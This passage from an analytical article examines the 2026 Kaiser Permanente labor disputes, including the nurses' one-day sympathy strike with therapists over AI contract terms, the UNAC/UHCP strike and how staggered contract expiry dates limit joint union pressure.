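Apart from AI, little about the March strike was new. The unions, the one-day format and the rally in Oakland were all familiar. CNA's president had already used nearly the same sentence about an injury to one being an injury to all in National Nurses United's announcement of the 2021 strike, *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike Nov. 19*. Nurses had also shared the strikers' grievances before. Benefit cuts threatened them too in 2011, and in 2012 a CNA leader criticized Kaiser for refusing to bargain over mental health staffing.

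The timing was more unusual because CNA was less than four months from opening its own talks in March 2026. In 2011 and 2012 it had a contract that lasted until 2014, and in 2018 it had settled with Kaiser earlier in the year. This time, shortly before asking for AI terms themselves, the nurses could show Kaiser that they would strike over AI.

Contract language on AI can also spread easily from one union's contract to another's. Kaiser offered the therapists a committee modeled on its agreement with the Alliance, and it could later offer CNA whatever the therapists accepted. A weak promise to the therapists would have helped Kaiser, but CNA could have asked for the same terms if the promise had been firm. This is the best reason to think the nurses had a practical interest in the therapists' dispute. It also means unions can benefit from a strike they did not join. CNA's allies complained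 of this in 2011, when SEIU had a "me-too" agreement entitling its members to better terms that other unions won from Kaiser.

### The UNAC/UHCP strike

The therapists had missed a chance to strike alongside a much larger group that winter. UNAC/UHCP began an open-ended strike of 31,000 nurses and other health workers in California and Hawaii on January 26 (Xu, 2026, *Kaiser Nurses and Health Care Workers Strike in California and Hawaii*). The same workers had already struck for five days in October. Kaiser planned to keep its hospitals and most medical offices open, but warned that it might postpone some operations or move appointments online (Becker's Hospital Review, *31,000 Kaiser workers begin open-ended strike*).

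UNAC/UHCP's members returned to work on February 24 without a tentative agreement. The deal reached in March raised pay by 21.5% over four years, the same total Kaiser was offering when the strike began. The strike may have changed other terms. LA Fed's *UNAC/UHCP Reaches Tentative Agreement with Kaiser* (2026), from the Los Angeles labor federation, lists protections on staffing, workload, scheduling and AI, as well as first contracts for some groups. But four weeks on strike by a group larger than CNA's Kaiser membership did not increase the total raise Kaiser offered, which is some evidence that a longer strike than the one on March 18 would not have forced Kaiser to give in.

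NUHW's therapists visited the strikers' picket lines, but their own strike vote closed too late for them to join the walkout. WSWS is right that an earlier vote could have put both groups on strike together, but its claim that NUHW "forced" members to stay at work ignores their vote for a one-day strike. It is unclear whether CNA publicly supported UNAC/UHCP, and CNA does not appear to have called a sympathy strike.

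CNA's absence reduced the size of the strike more than the therapists' absence did. CNA's nurses would have added about 75% to UNAC/UHCP's numbers, while the therapists would have added less than 8%.

### How expiry dates limit joint pressure

A union can usually strike for its own demands only after its contract expires. Kaiser's unions have contracts that end in different years, so at any given time most of them can strike only in sympathy with another union, if at all.

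| Union | Contract on March 18, 2026 | Contract in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NUHW, Northern California | Expired September 30, 2025 | New four-year contract |
| CNA, Northern California | In force until August 31, 2026 | Expired, with no new one announced |
| UNAC/UHCP | New contract two days from ratification | In force until September 30, 2029 |
| Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions | In force until September 30, 2027 | In force until September 30, 2027 |

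The Coalition, the other large group of partner unions, had 85,000 members when it ratified its contract in 2023, according to Newsday's *Kaiser Permanente workers ratify contract after strike over wages and staffing levels*.

Staggered contract dates let Kaiser deal with one union at a time. It can line up replacements for a single strike and then settle, after which that union can't strike for better terms for several years. Two days after the March 18 strike, UNAC/UHCP announced that its members had ratified their contract. They had put the most pressure on Kaiser that winter, and they were settling just as the nurses joined the therapists.

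Contract dates don't explain everything, because a union can keep working after its contract expires until another union is free to strike. NUHW and UNAC/UHCP were both out of contract during the winter, and NUHW and CNA both were from September 1, 2026. The therapists and nurses could then, in principle, have struck together for their own AI demands, but they don't appear to have done so before NUHW settled.

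Something similar happened in 2022. NUHW ended its ten-week strike with a tentative agreement on October 18, described in Kaiser Permanente's *KP and NUHW reach tentative agreement* (2022). CNA had called a two-day strike for November 21 and 22 but reached its own deal before it began, according to National Nurses United's *Largest private-sector nurses strike averted*.

Waiting for another union also costs members money. Kaiser refused to backdate the therapists' raises, so they kept earning their old pay for as long as NUHW waited for CNA's contract to expire.

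Unions can instead ask for contracts that expire on the same date. Pleasanton Weekly's *Kaiser Permanente health care workers ratify new contract* (2026) reported that all the contracts UNAC/UHCP had ratified now expire together, for the first time in more than 20 years. UFCW Local 400, another union at Kaiser, also won a common expiration date for its locals and told members this made them stronger.

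The therapists may have gained a better expiration date for joint action, though it attracted little attention. Kaiser and NUHW have tended to start a new contract from the date the old one ended, so the four-year agreement they reached in October 2022 expired less than three years later. If they did the same in 2026, the therapists' new contract will end on September 30, 2029, the same day as UNAC/UHCP's. A three-year CNA contract would end close to that date, in August 2029, but a four-year contract like its last one would end 11 months after it.

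### The talks after the strike

Kaiser did not change its position on AI right away. Kaiser and NUHW met on March 25 and 31, and the union made counterproposals on new technology and wages. In its April 2 message to the therapists, Kaiser still refused to accept contract limits on its use of technology. Its pay offer had not changed by August.

The only visible change was the advisory AI committee, which Kaiser Permanente described in June as a new proposal. The strike may well have encouraged Kaiser to offer something on AI. But Kaiser already had a model in its agreement with the Alliance, whose text dated from the previous August, and might have offered the therapists a version anyway. Even if the strike produced the offer, the committee was a small concession.

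NUHW rejected the committee, and the two sides agreed to mediation, which Kaiser Permanente announced for August 11 to 14. The therapists ratified a four-year contract about three months later, apparently in November 2026. Its AI terms are a better measure of what they gained than the pay, because Kaiser had refused for almost a year to give them a binding promise on AI. Even a strong AI clause would be hard to credit to the nurses, because in the eight months after the strike NUHW also filed a second complaint with the state and took its case to San Francisco's supervisors, while Kaiser faced talks with CNA and the prospect of another strike by the therapists.

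CNA's own talks opened on July 7, according to Kaiser Permanente, and its nurses picketed in September. CNA does not appear to have published the wording of its proposals, reached a settlement or called another strike by early December.

If CNA wins a strong AI clause, the March strike will be only one possible reason, because the union had already negotiated a role for nurses in choosing technology at the University of California in November 2025. If Kaiser offered both unions the same terms, or either union refused to settle until the other had a deal, that would be better evidence that the two disputes had become linked. NUHW's separate settlement suggests that it did not wait for CNA.

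### Supervisors and lawmakers

The therapists' dispute came before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on July 21. Maxwell (2026), in *SF Supervisors Hold Hearing on Kaiser’s Push to Expand AI Use*, reported that clinicians said at the hearing that Kaiser's proposed contract changes would fundamentally alter how it delivers mental health care. The board had adopted its resolution on AI by September 3, according to Gokhale.

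The strike probably made it easier for NUHW to get the supervisors' attention, but the hearing came four months later and was about the therapists' contract and patients' care. The city also had its own reason to ask questions because it is a large Kaiser customer, and its business gives the supervisors some influence even though their resolution isn't binding.

A state law on AI in health care would cover nurses and therapists from the same day, regardless of when their contracts expire or which union represents them. The unions have not achieved this by striking. Romeo reported in August that workers and policymakers were seeking safeguards through legislation as well as bargaining, and CNA has endorsed several AI bills. It is unclear whether CNA and NUHW have lobbied together for any of them.
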